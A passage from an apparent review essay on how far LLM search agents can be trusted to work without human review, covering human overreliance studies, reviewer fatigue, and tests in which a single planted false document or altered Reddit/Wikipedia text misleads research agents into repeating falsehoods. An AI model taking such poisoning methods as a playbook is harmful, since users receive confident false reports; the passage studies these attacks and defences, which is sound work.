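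Voting can work very well in the right conditions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that completed a million-step task by splitting it into small pieces and voting on them. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks increased. Each piece contained everything needed to work out the next move, which is rarely true when choosing a source on the web.

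A weak automatic check can still be worth running, but it can weaken the case for keeping a human reviewer. Suppose the earlier agent, with its 5% error rate and loss of €1,000 per error, gets a €1 check that catches 40% of the errors. The check prevents an average of €20 in losses per result and lowers the error rate to 3%. A person who costs €20 per result and catches 60% of the remaining errors then prevents only €18 in losses, so her review is no longer worth its cost, even though 3% of results are still wrong. She may also catch fewer than 60%, since the automatic check has already removed the easy errors.

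### Stopping too early

All of these calculations take the agent's error rate as given. One way an agent goes wrong is that it finds a plausible false claim and stops before finding the evidence against it. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this by planting a single false document among records that contain the truth, and agents often adopted the false answer. The paper also proves a theorem about how likely an agent is to keep going long enough. The theorem starts from the moment when the agent has seen the false claim and nothing that refutes it, and it uses three numbers:

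- m is the number of stages of progress the agent needs to refute the claim. One page can complete several stages, so m is not a count of pages.
- p is the lowest chance, at any point before the refutation, that one more search advances the agent by at least one stage.
- s is the highest chance, at any point before the refutation, that the agent stops.

With no limit on the number of searches, the agent's chance of refuting the claim before it stops is at least

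((1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p))<sup>m</sup>

In the formula, the agent stops at each turn with probability s, advances with probability (1 − s)p, or searches without progress. Turns without progress only delay the result, so the probability of advancing before stopping is (1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p). The agent has to advance m times before it stops.

With m = 3, p = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the agent each time has a 0.45/0.55, or 82%, chance of making progress before it stops, and a 55% chance of doing so all three times. Cutting the chance of stopping to 2% raises this guarantee to 89%. Better searching helps less here, since the guarantee would be only 73% if every search made progress but the chance of stopping stayed at 10%.

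With m = 3, p = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the guarantee is 32% for a limit of five further searches, 53% for ten, and 55% with no limit. Raising the limit from ten to a hundred adds at most two percentage points because an agent that has stopped doesn't use the rest of its search budget.

A person can restart a search that has ended too soon. Suppose the traveller reads each early answer and, without needing to know the right fee, tells the agent to keep looking half the time. The chance of a final stop at each turn falls from 10% to 5%, while the chance of progress stays at 45%, so the guarantee rises from 55% to 73%.

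The theorem describes a worst case, in which the agent repeats the false claim every time it stops before refuting it. A real agent might express doubt, or answer correctly from what it learned in training. It may also be less likely to stop at some points than at others, whereas the formula uses its highest chance of stopping throughout. So the 55% is a floor, and such an agent may be fooled less than 45% of the time. *DRNOISE* did not measure m, p or s for any real agent.

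The guarantee requires some chance of progress at every point, so it no longer holds if the consulate's site blocks the agent and no other page can refute the old fee. The agent may also refute €60 without finding €85, or see the refutation and repeat the false claim anyway. If it repeats the claim 10% of the time after seeing it refuted, a 55% chance of refuting the claim leaves up to a 51% chance that it gives the false answer.

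An agent with this weakness can still score perfectly on ordinary tests. *DRNOISE* constructs an example agent that always finds the right answer when the false document is absent, and always uses a refutation once it has one. When the false document is present, the agent stops at each stage with probability s, so across m stages it gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)<sup>m</sup>. For m = 3 and s = 0.1 that is 27%, even though every search brings the agent one stage closer to the truth.

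## Experiments on people who check AI answers

The earlier calculations assumed that a reviewer catches 60% or 30% of errors. Researchers have tried to measure how well people do this, usually by giving them an AI answer that the researchers know is wrong and seeing whether they accept it. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. Both matter here because an autonomous agent would replace real reviewers, many of whom check badly.

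### A wrong answer above the search results

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave each of 261 people recruited online one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and whether traction (pulling on the spine) helps low back pain. According to Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical trials, melatonin works and the other two treatments don't. Participants searched the web as they liked and then answered yes or no.

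One group saw ten ordinary links. A second group also saw an AI overview above the links, which the researchers had told the model to get wrong. A third group saw the wrong overview and a chatbot, or copilot, that coached them on judging sources without giving them the answer.

| | Ten links | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
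| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The incorrect overview cut people's accuracy by about 23 percentage points, to slightly below the 50% expected by chance, but hardly changed their confidence.

It is unclear whether the copilot helped. The group that used it was nearly 14 points less accurate than the group with ten links, but the p-value was 0.043 and the researchers had set a cut-off of 0.0125 because they were testing four hypotheses. They describe the copilot group's accuracy as matching the baseline, which is too generous because the sample was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

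One reason for the disappointing result may be that coaching took the place of searching. Nearly all the copilot's users chatted with it before they searched, for about three minutes on average in a study the researchers expected to last seven minutes. Most of them then opened no results. One complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Across the three groups, people who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. But careful people may be more likely to open results, so reading a page probably helps less than that comparison suggests.

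The group with ten links also got a third of its answers wrong, without AI. About 40% of the snippets in the results answered only yes, twice as many as answered only no. Of the first clicks that went to either kind, 97% went to a "yes". Across all three groups, 89% of participants were right about melatonin, where the answer is yes, but only 42% were right about antioxidants and 33% about traction. So most people who saw an overview that wrongly answered no about melatonin must have rejected it. A wrong overview seems to mislead people more when it agrees with what they already expect, though three questions are too few to be sure.

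Because the overview was always wrong, the experiment measures the harm from a wrong answer but not the benefit of a correct one. If a correct overview would have raised accuracy to 85%, overviews would give higher average accuracy than ten links as long as fewer than about 46% of overviews were wrong.

### Who decides to check

People might check AI answers more often if checking took less effort. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, put a "Web Search" button next to a chatbot and used a browser extension to record which pages people opened. Their 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions. Before answering each one, they saw the chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. They could use any other source, including other chatbots.

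Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened any. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference, so people did not focus their checking on the errors, as a reviewer with limited time needs to do.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary pages. This trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people brought to the experiment, but they measured it after participants had dealt with three wrong answers. Some of the low trust scores may therefore be a result of checking rather than a cause of it.

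People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer. They rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones, which slightly lowered their accuracy overall.

The chatbot's first answer had a large effect even though people were free to check it. With other factors held equal, the odds that a participant chose correctly were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right. For someone with a 30% chance of answering correctly after a wrong suggestion, that would mean a chance of about 77% after a right one. (The paper gives the actual percentages only in a chart, so these two are an illustration.)

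Opening more ordinary web pages did not measurably change accuracy. Yazan and colleagues think that people fixed on the first answer they saw and took a single agreeing page as confirmation. Agreeing pages were easy to find because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that Venezuela has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America, when the right answer was Colombia. Wikipedia's list of very biodiverse countries also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. A traveller could likewise "confirm" a €60 visa fee on another site that had copied the old guide.

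Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so as a way to check a chatbot's answers. Their data support this advice only weakly. Individual participants did no better on questions where they used more AI than usual, so people who consult several AI tools may simply be better at these questions. When the researchers analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, the benefit was significant only for the right ones. Using a second AI tool seems to have helped people confirm correct answers more than it helped them catch mistakes.

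Half the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". They had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as the other participants. The effect on accuracy was not significant, and the agreement result was one of many comparisons, so it needs repeating.

The researchers had planned to reuse questions that earlier AI search tools had failed to answer correctly, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of the six themselves. Better models may not make a reviewer's job easier, because the mistakes that remain tend to be those where the evidence itself is confusing, and it can confuse the reviewer too. Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Aslett and co-authors, in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate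 them as true.

### Citations, warnings and friction

Designers have tried to improve people's checking by changing what appears around the answer. The largest experiment covered here, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), had 4,927 American adults as participants. Li and Aral took answers Google's AI wrote to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, and changed only how the answers looked. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales.

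Adding references to AI answers raised trust, and it did so just as much when the researchers had replaced one of the references with a broken, invalid or invented one. Readers would have had to follow that particular reference to notice the problem, but the result does show that the mere presence of references reassures people. Those who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so references did encourage some checking.

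Highlighting uncertain passages in orange lowered trust. Highlighting uncertain passages in orange and well-supported ones in green also lowered trust, but by less. Li and Aral conclude that showing an AI system's confidence reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low, but they did not test green highlights alone. They also added the colours by hand, using orange for claims that other web pages contradicted, and it is sensible to trust an answer less after learning that other pages dispute it.

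The experiment measured trust, and a change in trust is good only if it follows a change in accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), is more useful on this point. They found that hardly anyone had directly studied what happens when the AI that a company, hospital or government office offers the public gives a wrong answer. The 18 earlier studies in their table mostly cover related situations, such as AI-assisted search, quizzes and simulated advice. All 18 examine whether people relied on the AI's answer, but only six examine whether people verified it, and two whether they doubted it. When reliance falls, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people caught the mistake or became more suspicious of everything.

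General warnings seem to be the least effective. Kıyak and co-authors found that the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and co-authors lowered people's general trust in AI, but this did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

More specific help worked better. In experiments by Kim and co-authors, explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, whereas links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits with Li and Aral's results, since a link can make an answer look better and also make it easier to check. When Cabrera and co-authors told people what kinds of cases an AI system tends to get wrong, people caught more of its errors in three tasks. Steyvers and co-authors changed the wording of a model's explanations to match its real confidence, which brought people's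 confidence closer to the model's accuracy. This only works if the model's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

Friction means making people think before they can use the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested one version on 400 people working on logic problems and numerical estimates. The AI's advice implied the answer without stating it, so users had to work it out. They also tested a standing disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words. According to Blanchard and colleagues, all three methods reduced overreliance in at least some settings but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad.

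Suppose, for example, that an AI system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Friction then makes her more suspicious, and both rates fall by ten percentage points. She now catches two more wrong answers but also rejects eight more right ones. Her overreliance has fallen, but her work has got worse unless accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true for a visa fee, but it isn't for most searches.

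### People and AI together

If people often accept wrong answers and reject right ones, their review may make a good system worse. The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of them did better alone.

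In these experiments, combining people with an AI system tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the system, but tended to do worse than the system alone when the system was better. Combinations also lowered performance on decisions, such as choosing between fixed options, and did relatively better on creating content. Most reviews of a search agent's work are decisions. If these patterns hold, human review will make results worse more often as agents improve, much as in Gwern's history of chess teams. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and usually involved a single prediction or suggestion, which is far simpler than a report with dozens of claims.

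In a newer study with similar results, Bean and co-authors gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Blanchard and colleagues report that people with an AI assistant identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The same models alone scored 94.9% and 56.3%. People with an assistant did no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home.

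Removing the people would not necessarily recover the whole difference, which Blanchard and colleagues attribute partly to the conversation between user and model. An autonomous agent would still depend on a sick person's description of the illness. Similarly, a traveller who forgets to mention that she holds two passports will get the wrong visa fee however well the agent searches.

### What people lose when they only watch

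All of these experiments were short. Bink and colleagues paid £1 for about seven minutes, and Li and Aral paid $2.40 for about fourteen. Yazan and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus of ten pence per question for accuracy. None of the participants had to live with the consequences of a wrong answer. Someone with a bad back would probably spend more than a few minutes finding out whether traction works, so the experiments may understate how carefully people check answers that matter to them.

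These experiments may also overstate how much people check. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* knew that the researchers were recording their browsing, and the search button was in front of them. The chatbot was wrong half the time, which gave them much more reason to be suspicious than a product that is wrong once in fifty answers. Nobody in these studies used the same system every day for a year, so they could neither learn its weak points nor get into the habit of trusting it.

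Research on older machines gives some idea of how long use affects the people who oversee them. Automation bias can show up in a single session, while complacency builds up as a system keeps working and its operator stops looking closely. Operators can also lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and understanding what it implies. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris called the result the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem, in which people who only watch a system have trouble taking over when it fails. The traveller who reads a finished trip plan is out of the loop. If the agent asks her at the last step whether to pay €60, she doesn't know that the consulate's page failed to load an hour ago, and she would have to reconstruct much of the search to find out.

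"Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, had already explained why such problems get worse as machines get better. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the jobs they couldn't automate, including watching the machine and taking over in an emergency. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process. The better the machine, the less often operators do the work themselves, so they have less of both.

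For search, the skills at risk would be those used in the seven jobs an agent takes over, such as judging a source or knowing when to keep looking. Someone who has not compared sources for a year may no longer notice that a report relies on only one source.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. Two of the three had argued in 2025 against developing fully autonomous agents, and the new paper argues that agents also undermine the usual alternative, human oversight. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than she can read them, and it repeatedly interrupts her for approval until she stops paying attention to what she approves. She also gets less practice at the task itself, so she becomes a worse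 judge of the agent's work.

They add that training could reinforce the problem, because developers use people's approvals as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will weaken the next review further.

Some parts of this argument have much more evidence than others. The claim that people take shortcuts when they supervise agents has direct support. In a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, experienced developers who worked with coding agents tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study describes how people supervise agents now, so it doesn't show that they used to do it better.

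Mitchell and colleagues support the claim that skills decline mostly with evidence from other uses of AI. They cite an observational study of doctors who used AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies, and a small experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Neither study involved agents, and in both, people used AI as an assistant rather than supervising it. Some of the evidence about agents comes from blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post. The training loop is a hypothesis, and they call it "potential." Bainbridge's irony is a plausible prediction about people who oversee agents, but none of this evidence follows the same overseers over time to see whether their skills decline.

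Their remedies do not all depend on that prediction, because some would help even if people are just inattentive. Several add friction:

- The user writes down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- She chooses whether and when to see the AI's output at all.
- At important moments the system asks her what evidence would change her mind.
- The agent cannot take a consequential step until she has explicitly verified it, and it may have to show her alternatives instead of one recommendation.

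Bo, Wan and Anderson's results suggest caution about friction that only makes people more suspicious. Having users write down their own view first could do more, since it gives them something to compare with the agent's answer. But they then do part of the work themselves, so the agent saves them less. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users like such systems less.

Other remedies save reviewers' attention for the decisions that need it. Designers can set limits within which the agent needs no approval, group related actions so that the user reviews them together, and let software check whatever requires no judgement. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, occasionally have them do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for the number of results they approve. They can also make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving a result.

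For decisions about autonomy, the most useful remedy may be the canary, a known mistake that the employer plants in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airport security scanners do something similar when they sometimes add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is about 40%, and her employer can use that figure in the calculation instead of guessing. Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the figure will be misleading. Planting them also makes errors more common, which may keep the reviewer more alert.

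Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking reviewers' behaviour as well. A reviewer who still approves plans in a few seconds as they get more complicated has probably stopped reading them. The researchers warn that an employer could use these records to judge staff, and reviewers who know what the software measures can avoid being flagged by waiting before they click.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that the tasks differ, because a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions as it works. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before agents change again. To the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, they answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that training on users' preferences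 is a poor way to build them if those users prefer answers that discourage checking. This reply is strongest for systems that learn mainly from approval. It is weaker for an agent that developers can test against known answers, because a tired reviewer's opinion doesn't affect the score.

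## Controlled tests of agents working alone

Most tests of search agents count correct answers to hard questions. They show whether an agent can find the truth, but not whether it would reject a false page, because a test may not contain one. *DRNOISE*, the source of the theorem about agents that stop too early, tests this by giving each agent the same 100 questions twice. In the first run, the agent could search truthful records mixed into a large collection of background documents. The second run added one document that stated a wrong answer and changed nothing else.

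### One false document

No single record states the right answer to a question, so the agent has to work it out from directories, ledgers, delivery logs and similar records. The researchers wrote two sets of records for each question, and either set is enough to reach the answer. The false document instead states the wrong answer in one sentence and looks like an ordinary news item or summary.

One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The right answer is Brindle Components. An agent that relied on the first set of records would have to:

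1. Find the supplier directory, where Brindle Components has the code V-73, Orison Fabrication V-18 and Tern Alloy V-44.
2. Look up when the certificate for each code expires.
3. Find out which shipments belong to which code and compare their scheduled and actual arrival times.
4. Rule out every supplier that fails either condition.

The second set leads to the same answer through payment accounts and gate records of punctuality. The false document is a short article from an invented trade publication, ProcurementPulse. It names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. An agent can reject the article with a single record, such as a late delivery by Orison, but to name Brindle it needs all of Brindle's records and enough about the other suppliers to exclude them. So an agent can learn that the article is wrong well before it knows the right answer.

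The researchers tested five models in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and working loop. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
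| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column shows how often an agent gave the false answer, when the false document was present, to questions it had answered correctly without it. One false document was usually enough to mislead an agent that could otherwise answer correctly. Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because its score was already so low without the document.

Accuracy without the false document was a poor guide to accuracy with it. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same without the document, but with it GPT-5.4 kept about a fifth of its score and MiMo v2.5 kept almost none.

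The result doesn't depend on one harness, since GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% in a single run in MiroFlow, a different research system. The ten yes-or-no questions, where any wrong answer is automatically the planted one, don't explain the result either. In one run that the researchers analysed closely, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on at least 87% of the other questions it had first answered correctly.

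### Where the agents went wrong

In that run, GPT-5.4's searches returned the false document and at least one truthful record for every question. But with the false document present, the agent searched 4.5 times per question instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45. It had a complete set for only 10 of the 68 questions on which it switched from the right answer to the false one.

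This looks like the early stopping that the theorem describes, but stopping can't be the whole explanation. Even without the false document, the agent answered 81 questions correctly with a complete set of records for only 45, so it could often answer correctly from partial records. In some runs it had the evidence and still answered wrongly. One question like the Brindle one asked about April deliveries. By its seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings met both conditions. It also had a record of a shipment from Rook Machining, the false answer, that was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, and the agent answered Rook Machining.

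The researchers chose that case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. A human reviewer could have found the mistake by reading the log of that run, without any new searches, but the answer alone would have shown them only a supplier's name.

To find out what would help, the researchers changed one thing at a time. All the experiments start from the same run, in which GPT-5.4 got 12 questions right, rather than from its average of 15.7.

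| What the researchers changed | Correct out of 100, with a false document |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Told the agent to verify its answer and keep searching | 28 |
| Warned it that summaries may be wrong and told it to check them against records | 67 |
| Required it to cite at least two records before answering | 64 |
| Presented the false claim as an anonymous forum post | 35 |
| Presented the false claim as an official audit report | 12 |
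| Replaced one set of records with a report that states the truth | 63 |
| Gave the agent every record at the start | 91 |

A general instruction to verify had little effect. The two specific instructions helped much more, but they were tailored to the test's false documents, and the developer of a web agent rarely knows in advance what a false page will look like. Telling the agent to prefer records over summaries worked because every false document in the test was a summary. If one had been a ledger entry, the same instruction could have made the agent more likely to believe it.

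The most encouraging result is in the last row, where GPT-5.4 was given every record. It answered all 100 questions correctly when there was no false document and 91 when there was one. Since it missed only nine, it must have answered at least 59 of the 68 switched questions correctly when it didn't have to search. The model can reconcile conflicting documents, but as a search agent it often doesn't collect them, or doesn't use them after it has.

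It is harder to judge how far this applies to real research. The researchers invented the suppliers and stated the falsehood directly but the truth only indirectly, whereas on the web somebody has often stated the truth plainly, as the consulate's page does for the visa fee. The experiment that added a truthful report is closer to real web research, and GPT-5.4 still switched its answer on 29 of the 81 questions it had first answered correctly, or 36%. The agents also saw only extracts of about 512 tokens (a few hundred words) and couldn't open a whole document.

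Every question in the second round had a false document available, which is not true of real questions. If such a document existed for 5% of questions, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy would fall only from 81.7% to about 78.4%. An ordinary test or a user could miss a drop that small, but in nearly all the additional errors the model would confidently repeat something false.

OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.4, and they may check more without being told. The results with better instructions suggest there is room to improve, since GPT-5.4 already had most of the ability it needed.

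### Other kinds of misleading evidence

A true document can still mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question, as if the traveller's agent had found the correct fee for another type of visa. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and test, far less than in *DRNOISE*. The drop varied widely. On one set of questions, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 69.3% to 52.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points from 74.3%.

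According to the logs for a sample of 100 questions, previews of the added documents appeared in both agents' search results every time, but Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of those documents in 74 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 2. Choosing what to open is one of the seven jobs that a search engine leaves to its user, and it seems to have protected Gemini 3 Flash better than careful reading could have.

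An agent could also give less weight to sources that look unreliable, but some agents don't. *DeepStress* (2026) gradually lowered the quality of the documents that agents retrieved, including how trustworthy they appeared. Search-R1, an open-weight agent, stayed between 78% and 80% correct however untrustworthy its sources looked, and it declined to answer no more often than before. Ignoring these warning signs did no harm in that test, but an agent that ignores them will also do so when the source is wrong. When worse documents hurt Search-R1's accuracy, it mostly answered anyway, and in the worst case its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%.

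GPT-5-mini reacted differently to worse documents. At a low reasoning setting, it declined to answer in 22.5% of cases, up from 14.0%. At a high setting, it kept searching and ran out of its search allowance in 62.7% of cases, up from 32.0%. Declining is useful only if somebody else can take the question, and running out of searches costs money without producing an answer, but both are safer than a wrong answer in a report that nobody checks.

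Misleading information can affect long reports as well as short answers. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested seven deep research set-ups, one of them a commercial product, with 5,933 pieces of misleading information. Agents sometimes repeated the false conclusions in their final reports after only limited exposure.

Pages that anyone can edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, are among the easiest on the live web to falsify. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available research systems. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from such sites. Google's Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% of the citations in its reports from them.

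The researchers then tested what happens when one of these pages contains a false recommendation. They changed the text on its way to the agent, not on the web itself. The altered text reached the agent in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs repeated the recommendation. One report called a fictional restaurant near Austin "highly recommended". In a separate test on 460 questions about medical supplements, one altered page led agents to recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

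In *DRNOISE*, records contradicted the claim about Orison Fabrication, but no web page contradicts the false claim that a restaurant exists. These agents would have to notice that only one source mentions the restaurant and treat that as a reason for doubt. Following the link won't expose the mistake, just as it didn't with the outdated visa guide. A reader would have to look for the restaurant elsewhere, such as on a map.

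Zhang and colleagues also tried several defences. Blocking all user-written pages worked but made the reports worse, because those pages contain much useful information that is hard to find elsewhere. Automatic filters on what the agent read and wrote did not reliably detect the false content. The researchers couldn't run the full test on commercial products without putting false text on the live web, so it is unclear how often those products would repeat it.

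### Doing a task once and doing it every time

An agent may answer the same question differently tomorrow, even if it reads only accurate pages. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent is consistent, or whether it has other qualities that engineers demand of aircraft and nuclear plants. They divide reliability into consistency (whether repeated runs of a task give the same result), robustness (whether the agent still works when conditions change), predictability (whether its confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do).

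One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and handling files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The original τ-bench set had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors. Each model did every task five times, with deliberate randomness set as low as possible.

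Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40. The other has a 60% chance on every task. The researchers separate them with a measure they call outcome consistency:

C = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task. A task that always or never succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.04, provided there are enough runs to measure p well. Five runs are too few for that. An agent with an even chance on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because in so few runs its share of successes often lands far from half by luck. The scores are better for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

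Two other measures describe the same difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass∧k is the chance that all of them do. If the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

pass∧k = p<sup>k</sup>

With five runs, the erratic agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and an 8% chance of succeeding every time. For the steady agent, both figures average 60% across its tasks.

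Pass@k is the right measure when somebody can tell which run succeeded. A programmer can run five versions of a program against her tests and keep the one that passes, so even an erratic agent is very useful to her. A traveller with five reports that disagree about a visa fee can find the right one by checking the consulate's page. If nobody can tell which run is right, disagreement among the runs shows only that something is wrong. An agent that files a form every week by itself needs a high pass∧k, because each failure counts.

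Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, including the newest, meaning that agents often failed tasks they could solve on another attempt. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA their computing use varied widely from run to run. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task.

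The higher the success rate required, the shorter the tasks an agent can handle. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, therefore gives two lengths for a model, the length of task it completes half the time and the length it completes 80% of the time. As a rough estimate, if every step has the same chance of going wrong, the 80% length is about a third of the 50% length. An agent that completes ten-hour jobs half the time would then complete three-hour jobs 80% of the time, and it would reach 99% only on jobs of about nine minutes. Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so the true gap can be wider or narrower.

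Consistency is worth little if the agent is consistently wrong. In the *DRNOISE* experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash got exactly 1% of its answers right in each of three runs with the false documents, yet the consistency formula would give it a score close to 1.

### Knowing when to ask for help

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail, renamed data fields, changed date formats and reworded the instructions, then compared each agent's accuracy with its accuracy under normal conditions. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA, and models differed widely. A reworded customer service request still leads to one of a few permitted actions, but on the open web a slightly different reading can send the agent on a different search, and every later step builds on it. A traveller who asks "what does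 it cost to enter" instead of "what is the visa fee" might therefore get a different answer.

Predictability matters most for an agent that has to decide when to involve a person. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, they grouped tasks by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. To measure discrimination, they paired every success with every failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success.

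Calibration improved clearly in recent models, most of all in the Claude family. Discrimination improved on customer service tasks, but it barely improved on GAIA and got worse there in some of the newest models. So on the tasks closest to web research, an agent may know that it is right about 70% of the time but not which of its answers are wrong. The rule for when to ask would then be almost useless, as it was for the agent that reported 95% confidence in every answer.

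The researchers asked the models to state their confidence in words because people who use commercial models usually can't see any other sign of it. Methods that look inside a model, or train a separate program to predict failures, might do better. Developers with the necessary access could use these methods, but ordinary users couldn't check whether they work.

To measure safety, the researchers had GPT-4o check the record of each run for broken rules and the harm they could cause. The newest models broke rules much less often, and most violations were minor. On the customer-service tasks, the most common problem was a wrong amount in a charge or refund. The researchers multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity, but they leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time would look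 fine in an average.

Over the 24 months in which these models came out, accuracy rose steadily while the overall score rose only a little. It improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. This may be partly because the score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most models already cope almost perfectly with broken tools and new formats, which leaves robustness little room to rise. But the predictability part rises with accuracy alone, because it uses the Brier score, which penalises the gap between stated confidence and the actual result. An agent that always says 50% and is right half the time scores 0.75, while one that always says 95% and is right 95% of the time scores about 0.95, even though it is no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Even with that advantage, the newer models did not improve much overall.

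Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is also consistent and well calibrated. They don't accept that the problem will therefore solve itself, because current agents are far from always right and people keep giving better agents harder work. As long as agents make mistakes, it matters whether somebody can identify in advance the tasks they will fail. They conclude that the standard should rise with autonomy, since an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a good assistant to somebody who reviews its work without being fit to replace her.

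The test used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each. A harness that makes the agent check its work, or that runs it several times and compares the answers, could produce different results.

### Whether the report suits the person who asked

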